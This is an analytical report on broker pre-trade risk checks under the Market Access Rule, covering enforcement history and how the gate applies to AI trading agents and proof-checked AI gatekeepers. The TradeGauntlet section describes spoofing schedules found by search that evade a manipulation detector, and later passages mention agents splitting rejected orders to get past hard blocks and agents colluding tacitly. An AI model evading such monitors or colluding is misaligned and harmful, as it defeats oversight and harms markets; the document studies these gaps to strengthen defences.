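The FCA fined Citi £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Reuters' *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* (2024) called the total of £61.6 million, or about $78 million, one of the largest British fines for control failures since the financial crisis. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a further German fine of €12.975 million against Citi's Frankfurt unit. Markets Media (2024) reported that the unit had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it. The British fines alone were more than one and a half times Citi's trading loss, a far larger proportion than at Knight, although the PRA's fine also covered weaknesses going back to 2018.

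Citi's checks stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken basket by value, but the orders they let through cost Citi $48 million and probably disrupted markets in several countries. The checks worked best on the most absurd orders. If a trader mistakenly entered a $1.4 billion basket spread evenly over the same 349 stocks, each order would be worth about $4 million, and the basket would probably pass every hard limit Citi introduced after the accident, including the $4 billion limit on baskets. Only a soft block, or someone watching the alerts, could then stop it.

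## Fifteen years of enforcing the Market Access Rule

Knight's failure shows only how one broker's checks performed on one morning. The best evidence of whether the Market Access Rule has stayed within its purpose is what regulators have asked of brokers since 2011. The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges all enforce the rule, with the exchanges disciplining their own members.

FINRA inspects brokers and, since December 2017, has published summaries of what its examiners find. These reports list findings, which are shortcomings examiners saw at some firms, and usually "effective practices" that FINRA commends. Neither is a rule, but it would be unwise for a broker to ignore them.

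The reports for 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 all have a section on market access. The 2023 report left the subject out and added a topic on manipulative trading (FINRA, 2023). When market access returned a year later, FINRA labelled it "new for 2024", so its labels are a poor guide to whether the rule's scope has grown. Comparing each item with what the SEC wrote in 2010 is a better test.

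| What FINRA raised | Earliest of the seven reports | Compared with the SEC's 2010 release |
|---|---|---|
| Bond orders without proper checks | 2017 | Already there |
| Vendors controlling a broker's limits | 2017 | Already there |
| Temporary increases in limits | 2017 | Stricter reading |
| Market-impact checks | 2017, as an effective practice | Stricter reading, partly new remit |
| Post-trade review for manipulation | 2019 | Already there |
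| Order types excluded from checks | 2024 | Already there |
| Limits that ignore exchanges' price limits and available liquidity | 2024 | Stricter reading |
| Total messages across all connections | 2025 | Probably new remit |

### Old requirements that brokers had not met

The SEC wrote in 2010 that the rule covered debt securities. In 2017, FINRA found that some firms did not apply it to some or all of their bond trading. Some had only warnings that did not stop an order. One firm's system blocked orders only after a customer had exceeded the limit, so a customer who had used $990,000 of a $1 million limit could still have placed a $50 million order. Other firms had proper checks but did not extend them to new trading systems when they connected to them.

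FINRA's 2026 report still listed missing or unreasonable pre-trade checks on bond orders, 14 years after the compliance deadline for bonds. This is remit erosion, or perhaps firms never built the checks that the rule required.

Brokers' reliance on vendors is also an old problem. In 2017 FINRA described firms that let an alternative trading system set the limits on their bond orders. Some of these firms did not know their limits and could not see during the day how much of them they had used. In 2018 FINRA added that some firms let vendors adjust checks without the firm's prior approval. The SEC had barred this from the start by requiring brokers to have direct and exclusive control of their checks. The 2026 report extends the criticism to limits set by exchanges and to orders of every kind, but the original rule already covered both.

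FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2024) is the first to include the finding on excluded order types, with limit-on-close orders as the example. These orders trade only in the auction that ends the day, and a buyer who wants to be sure the order fills may bid well above the current price. An ordinary price check would block many such orders, so some firms exempted them. The 2026 report adds market maker peg orders, whose prices follow the market automatically, and "other aggressively priced order types".

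FINRA does not require the same limit for every order type, but it asks firms how they document any special provisions. A broker that normally rejects prices more than 10% from the market might allow 25% in the closing auction. If the broker exempted auction orders entirely, no price check would catch a buyer who typed ten times the intended price.

The SEC's 2010 release already included the duty to monitor trades for manipulation, although this looks more like a demand that has grown over time. FINRA's *Direct Market Access Controls* (2019) found that some brokers with several access systems could not combine their records in time. If a customer pushes up a share price with purchases through one system and sells through another, staff who review either system alone will see only the purchases or only the sales.

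FINRA mentioned such reviews only as an effective practice in its 2022 and 2024 reports. In its 2025 report, it listed the failure to conduct them as a separate finding, no longer limited to brokers with several systems. This made the demand more prominent but did not change the underlying duty. That duty falls mainly on surveillance staff, so it adds little to what the automatic gate has to do before a trade.

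### Where regulators asked for more

Brokers often raise a client's credit limit for a day, for example when a share index changes its members and funds have to trade heavily. The SEC expected brokers to keep limits appropriate and document how they set them, but it did not specify how a temporary increase should end. In 2017 FINRA found increases that firms had not properly documented or reversed. In 2019 it reported that some firms reset limits manually or late. By 2022 it was asking whether firms had automated controls to restore the old limit.

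This is a stricter but sensible reading of the rule. If someone raises a fund's limit from $1 million to $5 million for one day and nobody resets it for a month, the fund can run up exposure of five times its normal limit on about 20 trading days instead of one. An expiry date on the change would prevent this, and would have prevented the similar lapse at Citi, where a price threshold stayed loose for two years.

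Regulators also became more specific about the size of limits. They needed no new standard for the early cases. In 2018 FINRA described a credit limit of several billion dollars for a client whose average daily use was hundreds of thousands of dollars. The limit was roughly 10,000 times the client's normal use, so it hardly restricted the client's trading.

By 2024 FINRA expected firms to reason more carefully, and it criticised those that ignored exchanges' price limits, the liquidity available in a security, or the time that liquidity takes to recover after a trade. Suppose sellers are offering 10,000 shares near the current price, and new offers take a minute to arrive. Ten buy orders for 5,000 shares each, sent within a few seconds, would exhaust the supply and push up the price, though no single order looks large. The SEC had already required brokers to block mistaken orders "over a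 short period of time", so FINRA was adding detail to an existing duty.

Market-impact checks are harder to classify. In 2017 FINRA recommended comparing large market orders with a security's average daily volume. In 2019 it criticised firms that had such a check but set the limit too high to block mistakes. In its 2024 report, it commended a way to measure the combined effect of many small orders.

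That method addresses a weakness in ordinary price checks. Suppose a faulty program buys shares in small orders, starting at $50, and the broker rejects any order priced more than 2% above the market. Each purchase pushes the market up, and the permitted price rises with it. The program could reach $60 without breaking the limit. If the broker instead compares each order's price with the $50 starting price, a 6% limit stops the program at $53.

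The same check would also block orders from a fund that knowingly accepts a higher price to finish a large purchase. To the extent that brokers use it to stop such orders, its remit has grown. FINRA still calls the check an effective practice and says firms should base it on their business and past orders.

The limit on messages is the clearest candidate for an addition to the rule's scope. In the 2025 report, FINRA criticised brokers that relied on separate control systems and failed to add up a customer's messages across venues and ports (connections to a market). A customer with ten ports, each limited to 1,000 messages a second, can send 10,000 a second in all. Exposure multiplies in the same way when a broker applies a credit limit in full at each of several markets, a case the SEC dealt with in 2010.

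A flood of messages poses a different danger, however, because it could slow or overload a market's computers. It does not necessarily increase what a customer might owe, since messages include changes and cancellations as well as orders, and a cancellation reduces that amount. The financial checks that the SEC listed in 2010, unlike those in the European regulation on algorithmic trading, do not include a limit on messages. FINRA can still rely on the rule's general duty to manage "financial, regulatory, and other risks", which is broad enough to cover this danger and many others.

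Most of what FINRA added was therefore already in the 2010 release or followed from it. Over 15 years, the automatic gate was extended to perhaps one new harm and part of another, without an amendment to the rule. Many of the findings concern brokers that did not fully meet the original requirements.

### Learning the standard from other firms' penalties

Brokers have complained more about the rule's unclear requirements than about its growth. In their 2021 article *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert called the rule's first decade a textbook example of regulation by enforcement. Regulators had collected about $80 million in fines. Bashur and Eckert wrote that brokers had to infer the requirements from settlements with individual firms, speeches, and conversations between regulators and lawyers during investigations. The resulting unclear standards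 and "moving targets" made it expensive to keep systems up to date. They wanted the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges to publish formal interpretations instead.

The article was published through WilmerHale, a law firm that advises on securities regulation, so its slant against the regulators is unsurprising. Its criticism is a little harsh, since the SEC's staff had published answers to common questions in 2014 and FINRA had issued several sets of findings. But the answers largely let brokers decide the size of limits, and the findings rarely included numbers.

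The $80 million is about a sixth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. Divided among the roughly 1,375 brokers that the SEC expected the rule to cover, it comes to about $58,000 each over ten years, less than the $83,000 that the SEC expected the average broker to spend on initial compliance.

The SEC had already addressed part of the criticism when it rejected a "one-size-fits-all" standard, and commenters at the time generally supported the "reasonably designed" wording. A single dollar limit for all brokers would be either too high to restrain small brokers or too low for large ones to trade normally.

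That reply is a reason to let limits differ between firms, but not to make firms learn from other firms' settlements how regulators judge those limits. Regulators could publish worked examples for several types of broker without imposing the same limit on all of them. FINRA did something close to this in 2017, when it described a volume limit of 500% of a security's average daily trading as unreasonable.

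Flexibility also makes the broker's written reasons very important. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* summarises a settlement with an unnamed firm that had several layers of checks but no record of why it had chosen their limits. FINRA concluded that, without such records, some limits appeared too high. When a soft block stopped an order, the firm alerted reviewers but gave them no instructions on when to release it. The firm paid FINRA $84,375 of a combined $675,000 for this and similar matters.

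### A 5% limit and a 3% guideline

A 2026 settlement shows how regulators can use a number from one rule as a test under another. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the broker TD Securities agreed to a censure and an $85,000 fine. The alleged violations began by November 2021 at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024, and lasted until April 2026.

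FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives the figures. It does not name the firm, but its facts match. For shares priced above $50, the broker rejected orders more than 5% away from the market during regular hours. The exchange's separate guideline for deciding which trades are "clearly erroneous" is 3% for these shares.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a customer offers $104. The order passes the broker's check, which allows prices up to $105. But the exchange's guideline begins to treat trades as obvious mistakes at $103, so the broker was letting through orders between $103 and $105 that the exchange might regard as errors.

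The exchange had a reasonable point, but the Market Access Rule does not include the 3% guideline. The guideline applies to trades that have already happened, and a check set at 3% would also stop customers who really were willing to pay $104. Nasdaq Texas objected to the 5% limit because it exceeded the guideline and the firm gave no reasonable explanation, not because 5% was forbidden in itself. In effect, brokers may choose a looser limit if they can defend it. This is a stricter reading of the rule, but it does not change what the check is responsible for.

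The settlement covered three other weaknesses. Cowen's volume check blocked only orders larger than 500% of a security's 20-day average daily volume. If a stock averaged a million shares a day, the check would have allowed a single order for five million. Cowen later cut the limit to 30%, or 300,000 shares in this example. It also did not apply its price check when clients amended orders electronically, so a client could enter a sensible price and then change it to an absurd one. Until July 2025, Cowen had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

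The case partly supports the complaint about moving targets. A broker could fairly say in 2021 that nobody had told it to compare its price limit with the exchange's guideline. FINRA's findings did not mention exchanges' price limits until 2024, and even then they referred to different ones. The complaint does not hold for the 500% volume limit, because FINRA had called that exact figure unreasonable almost four years before the period in the settlement began.

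FindKnowDo also reports that Cowen had settled with four regulators in September 2023 over the same volume and soft-block problems, and had told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, which turned out to be untrue. But FX News Group reports that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history. FindKnowDo's account is more specific, and the exchange apparently treated the earlier settlements as a reason for a heavier penalty. If FindKnowDo is right, Cowen still had not corrected a known fault after four settlements. The new fine, including a related matter, was only $225,000.

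Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, charged UBS Securities with failing to have checks reasonably designed to stop mistaken orders, in a settlement it dates to 5 August 2026. Cboe gave two examples of suitable checks. One would reject orders "not reasonably related to the quoted price", almost the same words the SEC used in 2010. The other would consider the market impact of an order's child orders, which resembles FINRA's effective practice from 2024.

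Cboe joined the two examples with "and/or", so it did not say every broker must have a market-impact check. But a practice that FINRA had only commended now appears in a charge against a firm, which is how Bashur and Eckert said standards develop. Cboe also lists a March 2026 settlement with Global Execution Brokers under the Market Access Rule.

### A requirement that may disappear

The regulatory requirements that brokers' checks must cover change whenever the underlying law changes. FINRA's descriptions of the rule in its 2022 and 2024 reports mentioned digital or crypto assets that meet the legal definition of a security, but its 2025 description left them out. This edit did not change the rule, which applies to all securities on the markets it covers. However, a decision that a particular token is or is not a security would change which orders brokers have to check.

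A larger change may come from the SEC's plan to repeal the trade-through rule, Rule 611 of its Regulation NMS. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* explains that if one exchange displays an offer to sell a share at $29.99, another exchange generally may not sell it at $30.00 without first sending an order to take the better offer.

A broker can avoid the wait by using an intermarket sweep order, which instructs an exchange to trade immediately because the broker is also sending orders to take the better prices elsewhere. In 2010 the SEC included the conditions for using these orders in the checks a broker must make before an order enters the market, which made the trade-through rule part of those checks by reference.

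On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted to propose repealing the Order Protection Rule. The number of US stock exchanges had grown from about eight in 2005 to 17, and the SEC argued that the rule sustained small exchanges by practically forcing brokers to connect to them. It estimated that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections. The rule had also encouraged dozens of special order types, whose separate conditions add to what brokers' pre-trade checks must verify.

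If the SEC completes its repeal of Rule 611, brokers will no longer have to check the conditions that depend on it. The gate's remit will shrink, although its general instruction to ensure compliance with "all regulatory requirements" will stay the same. The regulator would be removing the task openly, after inviting comments, so this would not be remit erosion.

The repeal might also have the opposite effect, requiring some routing brokers to apply the full set of market access checks. Routing brokers are exempt from most of these checks when they send orders elsewhere solely to help a market comply with Rule 611 or with a similar plan for options. Without Rule 611, the share-trading part of that exemption would have nothing to refer to unless the SEC rewrites it. WilmerHale notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to other provisions, which would be the natural place to settle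 this.

Customers would still be protected by best execution, a broker's duty to use reasonable diligence to get them a good price. That duty is much harder to automate than a check for whether a better offer was on display, which is close to a yes-or-no question, because diligence depends on the size of the order, the speed of the market and the alternatives. FINRA requires brokers that do not review execution order by order to conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews, and recommends doing so at least every quarter.

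Critics at the SEC's public discussions before the proposal called best execution "neither enforced nor enforceable" in its present form. FINRA's chief legal officer, Bob Colby, said the SEC and FINRA would have to work on interpretations to give the duty substance. A simpler gate may therefore mean more work for the people who review trades afterwards and for the regulators who must define what reviewers should look for.

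### What nobody has counted

FINRA's findings show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. They refer to "some firms" without giving the number inspected or the share that failed. Missing bond checks appear in the findings for both 2017 and 2026, but the findings don't show whether, or by how much, the share of brokers without these checks fell in between.

The findings and settlements don't report how many mistaken orders brokers' checks blocked or how many legitimate orders they refused, so it is impossible to judge whether a tighter limit was an improvement. When the firm in the Nasdaq Texas case cut its volume limit from 500% to 30%, it must have become better at stopping enormous orders, but it may also have begun to stop legitimate orders from large institutions several times a day.

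A rough measure would not be hard to produce. When a check stops an order, the customer usually corrects it, abandons it or asks the broker to release it unchanged. If a broker stops 1,000 orders in a month, and customers correct 50, abandon 50 and have 900 released unchanged, at least 90% of the stops probably interrupted orders that customers intended. If another broker stops 100 orders and customers correct 60 of them, its check is much more precise, although it may be missing more mistakes. To estimate how many, the broker would have to count the errors it discovered only after trading.

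The IEC already requires process plants to keep comparable records of how their interlocks perform. FINRA commends brokers whose staff record their reason for releasing each order stopped by a soft block, so some firms should have much of the necessary data. But they have little reason to publish it while a regulator could use a high error count against them.

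## AI trading agents and existing pre-trade checks

On 27 May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok to a brokerage account. The agents can pick shares and send orders for the customer. Orders that go to an exchange must first pass the checks that the SEC wrote in 2010 with hedge funds and faulty programs in mind, so brokers already apply an established gate to AI agents.

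### An agent with its own account

Robinhood (2026) connects agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money deposited there. At launch, the agent could only buy shares and sell shares it held. If a customer deposits $2,000, the agent cannot lose more than that.

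That limit is simple and probably does more to protect the customer than anything else in the product, but it protects only the customer's money. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's other accounts. Once the customer shares this data with an AI provider, Robinhood's security no longer protects it.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. It does not say that the agent must run the simulation first. If the agent can skip the simulation, the warnings are advice, like the overfill alarm that relies on staff to close the valve. Customers can also tell the agent to trade without asking them.

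Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default. It also says that agents will soon trade continuously or on a schedule. These features are hard to combine, because an agent that finds an opportunity while its owner is unavailable must either wait or trade without approval.

The agents' range grew quickly. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood has added options, cryptocurrency and its own in-app agent. WatersTechnology's *Stopgaps and fail-safes* reports that TradeStation, another US broker, also offers agents a direct connection.

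Robinhood tells customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents they connect, and that they bear the losses. The disclaimer does not change what the Market Access Rule requires. The broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange, whether that is Robinhood or a firm Robinhood passes the order to, must run the same checks as it would on an order the customer typed.

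Large financial firms have been more cautious with their own money. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of responding firms used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These percentages are rough because only about 100 British firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

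### What the order alone reveals

A broker's computer checks an order's price, size and exposure using the order itself, current market data and the customer's account. The check does not depend on how the order was chosen. If a share trades at $50 and an order offers $500, the computer rejects it whether a person mistyped the price, a program used stale data or a language model generated a false number. This is an advantage with AI agents because the check works even if nobody understands the model.

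Pre-trade checks leave large gaps because they don't compare orders with the customer's instructions. One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells an agent to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose the agent misreads this as 0.2%. It would buy on many more days than the customer wanted, and 20 purchases would use up a $2,000 deposit. Every order would have a sensible price and a small size, so the broker's checks would pass them all. Only a comparison with the customer's instruction would reveal the mistake, and the broker may never have seen it.

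Intent is even harder to check. In spoofing, a trader places large buy orders to make demand look strong, sells at the higher price that results, and cancels the buy orders before they trade. An honest market maker, who continuously offers to buy and sell, also cancels many orders, usually because the price has moved. The two might send identical orders for a while. They differ in whether the trader meant to cancel from the start, which isn't recorded in the orders.

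### Two Claude agents behind a gate

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how pre-trade checks affect AI traders. One trader at a time was tested in a simulated market for a single security. The AI traders were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute during each 12-minute session, the model received the state of the market, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

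The models had two legitimate tasks. One was to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply. The other was to act as a market maker without holding a position of more than 30 lots. In some sessions the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The researchers ran both tasks in markets where other traders withdrew, where a trend reversed and where the price jumped.

They compared trading without a gate to trading behind two versions of one:

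- The per-order gate rejected any order larger than twice the usual quantity on offer at the best price. It also rejected orders that would give the trader a third price level on one side of the market, or that would trade against the trader's own orders.
- The aggregate gate applied the same checks and also capped the trader's total open orders on each side at twice that usual quantity.

Separate software looked through the record afterwards for signs of manipulation. In 1,680 sessions, it found only one kind of problem. When acting as market makers, the models sometimes traded with themselves, because a new order matched one they had left open earlier. Such trades can create a false impression of activity, though nothing suggests that the models intended one. Haiku did this in 3 of 240 ungated sessions. Sonnet did it much more often:

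| Sonnet's prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate eliminated self-trades by rejecting every order that would cause one, but the models' own behavior did not improve. The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%, and most of that reduction had little to do with self-trading. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 16 prevented a self-trade, 9 came from the cap on total orders, and 63 came from the limit on price levels. Those 63 rejections probably stopped ordinary market making, because Sonnet had never triggered the alert for manipulative layering, which involves orders at several prices.

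The reminder worked well for Sonnet and did not detectably reduce trading. With Haiku, it reduced completed trades by about a fifth without detectably preventing any problems. A firm that relied on instructions would therefore have to retest them each time it changed models, whereas the gate blocks self-trades by any model.

Nandi and colleagues also prove that a gate can prevent a detector from ever raising an alert, so a broker could report zero alerts for years without learning anything about its agents. Let d be the usual quantity at the best price. Suppose the gate never admits an order that would take a trader's open orders on one side above 2d, and the detector raises an alert only if a suspicious group of orders reaches 3d. After the gate admits orders, they can only shrink, as they trade or the trader cancels them. If d stays the same, the group therefore never exceeds 2d, and the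 detector never raises an alert. The proof also covers a changing d.

### Spoofing in small pieces

The Claude agents had honest tasks, so the researchers wrote a program to test how the gate would perform against a manipulator. The program placed six buy or sell orders of 10 lots each, traded 2 lots on the opposite side, and cancelled whatever was left. A single order for 60 lots would have failed the per-order gate, but the six smaller ones passed.

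A search program then looked for schedules of orders that moved the price without raising an alert, and found some under every version of the gate. One schedule placed a 40-lot order near the best price, cancelled it, and placed another further away. When the trade happened, the only open order was just outside the range the detector checked.

In a market that reacted strongly to open orders, the original program gained 12.1 units a session from moving the price, but raised an alert every time. The schedule found by the search gained 9.8 without raising one. Capping total orders at twice the usual quantity cut the best gain to 6.1, and a cap at the usual quantity cut it to 3.3. (All these schedules still lost money overall, because their trades cost more than the price movements earned.)

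The tighter cap harmed honest traders, shutting out the simulated large market makers almost completely. The looser cap did much less harm, but its benefit depended on how markets were assumed to react. When only orders close to the best price could move the market, which seemed realistic based on a more detailed simulator, the looser cap removed between 0% and 24% of the gain.

A statistical detector did better, flagging all 2,400 sessions that used the searched schedules, although it had trained on schedules of the same general kind. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. A false alarm like that takes some of an analyst's time if it comes after trading ends, but in a pre-trade gate it would stop a legitimate business from trading. This supports the SEC's decision to let brokers look for manipulation after the trade, even now that some traders are AI agents.

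The researchers also asked Sonnet to design the evasive schedules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. That is encouraging, but they tried only one model and one wording, and the ordinary search program cannot refuse.

### A proof that an order obeys a rule

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter gate that would let an AI agent act only after a computer had proved that the action complied with the firm's rules. The gate uses Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check.

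Before trading begins, compliance staff write rules in English, and Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates them into Lean. If the translation contains a logical error, Lean rejects it and Aristotle tries again. The firm then stores the rules where the agent cannot change them.

The second stage runs whenever the agent proposes a trade, such as buying 50,000 Apple shares. Software between the agent and the market intercepts the request, looks up figures such as the firm's available capital, and turns the request into a mathematical statement that the order satisfies the stored rules. If the kernel verifies the statement, the order goes ahead. If it cannot, the software blocks the order, which is the safer default, and records the reason.

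The kernel proves only that certain numbers satisfy a certain formula, not that the numbers are right or that the formula expresses what the rule's author meant.

In Citigroup's accident, the price feed failed and the system displayed a value of −58,000,000. A kernel given that erroneous value would correctly prove that it was below a limit of $100 million.

The formula can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Rashie's example of a rule is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose the firm starts the day with $50 million and the agent sends a series of $4 million orders. The rule has at least three reasonable translations:

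| What the formal rule compares | Orders it allows |
|---|---|
| Each order with 10% of the capital at the start of the day | Any number |
| Each order with 10% of the capital still unspent | Three |
| The day's total orders with 10% of the capital at the start of the day | One |

All three are valid Lean, so the kernel would accept whichever one Aristotle produced. Rashie's sample trade is a market order with no price, so someone also has to decide which price the proof should assume.

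Rashie recognises part of this problem, noting that Lean guarantees correctness only relative to the formal statement. An attacker who got Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one would get a valid proof that the forbidden action was allowed. The proposed remedy is a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. This would keep "capital" from meaning two things in two rules, but people would still have to choose the right meaning.

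Some legal terms cannot be translated into conditions that a proof can check. The Market Access Rule requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls. A proof can show that an order is below $2 billion, as many of Citi's mistaken orders were, but not that $2 billion is an appropriate limit. Rashie's claim that the design "directly satisfies" the rule is therefore too strong. Rashie also argues that a filter that catches 99.9% of bad trades would fail the exclusive-control requirement, but that requirement concerns who may change the checks, not how often they work.

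The paper reports no tests of the system. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's Cedar, a language for deciding who may use which computer resources. Amazon measured how long it took to evaluate an access request against a model written in Lean, a different task from checking a new proof about a trade. Rashie plans a useful trial in which the system would check an agent's past actions and staff would compare the results with the decisions of human compliance reviewers.

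For a rule as simple as a maximum order value, an ordinary program that compares two numbers would give the same result as the Lean kernel. Lean is more useful where many rules interact. Amazon used it to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. A broker could prove that no combination of exemptions lets an order avoid every price check. Attempting such a proof might have exposed gaps like the ones FINRA found for limit-on-close orders, if the formal model included every route to the market.

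### When many agents react alike

No check on a single order can detect that thousands of other agents are doing the same thing. Suppose 50,000 customers each have $2,000 of shares in an account managed by an AI agent, and most of the agents run on the same few models. Bad news arrives, and all the agents decide to sell. They send $100 million of sell orders within minutes, but each order is tiny, correctly priced and covered by shares the customer owns.

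A broker could add up its customers' orders and stop them when the total became too large. This would be remit growth, because the broker would be blocking lawful orders to prevent a harm that no customer caused alone. It would also work poorly if the customers used five brokers, since each would see only some of the selling.

The Bank of England has raised this danger several times in 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and said they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that agents might behave collusively and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market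 stress*). The committee's assessment that month also considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

Trading agents can collude without communicating, which leaves no messages for a surveillance team to find. 凤凰网 describes a simulation at the Wharton School in which trading programs responded repeatedly to one another's actions and gradually arrived at manipulated prices.

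Shared suppliers are another reason to expect similar behaviour. In the British survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. One bad software update could affect many firms at once, causing a common-cause failure across the market.

The Bank also warned that relying on human oversight might no longer be realistic, according to Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*, a repost of an article from the Russian outlet RT. This is a reasonable concern for fast trading. If an agent sends one order a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each, the firm needs 30 reviewers working without a break. At Citi, a whole desk failed to act on 284 alerts that arrived in six seconds. But a customer whose agent rebalances a pension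 four times a year can easily approve each trade, so speed is a reason to limit human review to slow or unusual decisions rather than abandon it.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes one alternative under discussion, the "kill switch". Knight's losses show why a firm needs one for its own faulty software. Using a kill switch on many firms' agents at once would be riskier, because it would also stop the agents that were buying while others sold.

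### Supervising the agent outside the gate

Supervisors have so far left pre-trade checks largely unchanged and put most of their new demands on the people who run AI trading agents. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA acknowledges that neither the EU's main law on securities markets nor its detailed rules on trading algorithms specifically address AI. It recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment they already have to carry out, and does not propose a new kind of pre-trade check.

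In the briefing, ESMA also advises firms to consider testing AI models again after retraining them, because many small adjustments can add up to a large change in behaviour that nobody has tested. Algorithms should also be explainable, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Firms may find this difficult. In the British survey, only 24% said they deeply understood the AI systems they bought from others, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

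A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a person approve each order its AI agent proposes. ESMA still counts the order as algorithmic trading if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing.

Two parts of the briefing do concern the gate. Firms must apply size and value limits both to a large order and to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, and must add up the pieces. Traders should not be able to get past a hard block by splitting a rejected order, which an AI agent could easily try after reading the reason for the rejection. Both points make the existing checks harder to evade without changing their function.

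The other part is a small departure, because ESMA expects firms to consider, when setting their limits, whether the trading signals come from "deterministic or non-deterministic technologies", including generative AI. A firm might reject orders priced more than 5% from the market when an AI model chose the trade, but allow 10% for a conventional algorithm. The check would still compare two numbers, but the limit would depend on how the trade was chosen. To apply the right limit, the firm would need a reliable record of which orders came from AI.

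In the US, FINRA's 2026 report similarly names AI agents as a new area of risk because they might act without approval, exceed what the user intended or leak data. It recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The recommendation to track agents is hard to reconcile with Robinhood's statement that it does not monitor the agents its customers connect, although it does record their trades.

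Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reports that a paper on payments by the head of innovation at Britain's FCA and others suggested a "know your agent" framework. A firm would establish whom an agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable. Carolan also points out that brokers which charge for each trade profit from agents that trade around the clock, so they have a reason not to ask these questions too closely.

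If brokers answer the questions once, when a customer connects an agent, the pre-trade gate can stay as it is. Enforcing the answers on every order would require new checks at the gate. Some would be easy to add, such as a list of permitted shares or a maximum number of trades a day. But checking whether an order fits an instruction like "build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers" would require judgement, probably from another AI model, and the gate would then have the same weakness as the agent it was checking.

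## ARIA's AI gatekeeper tested against the two precedents

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build an AI gatekeeper that would check mathematical proofs instead of relying on another AI model's judgement. The agency's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. On an early programme page, ARIA promised safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

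### From a proposed action to a proof

One application Dalrymple suggested in the programme's 2024 thesis was balancing an electricity grid. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, or the grid's frequency drifts from its normal value (50 hertz in Britain). An AI controller might do this more cheaply than existing methods by deciding every few minutes which power stations should produce more and which batteries should charge, but a bad decision could black out a city.

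*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes designs of this kind as having three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

For the grid, the world model would be a mathematical description of how much power each line can carry, how quickly each station can change its output, and how demand and wind vary. AI systems would help write it, and engineers would audit it. Some quantities would have probabilities, but where too little is known to assign them, the model would give only a range of possible values.

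The safety specification states, in terms of that model, what must not happen. It might require a less than one-in-a-million chance that the grid frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz in the next hour. Dalrymple's own example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This comparison is useful because a storm can black out a grid however well the controller behaves.

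The verifier checks a proof that the controller meets the specification. Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI, but checking it can be simple. For example, finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A proof that comes with enough information for an easy check is called a proof certificate. The verifier can be a small program that people have themselves proved correct, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

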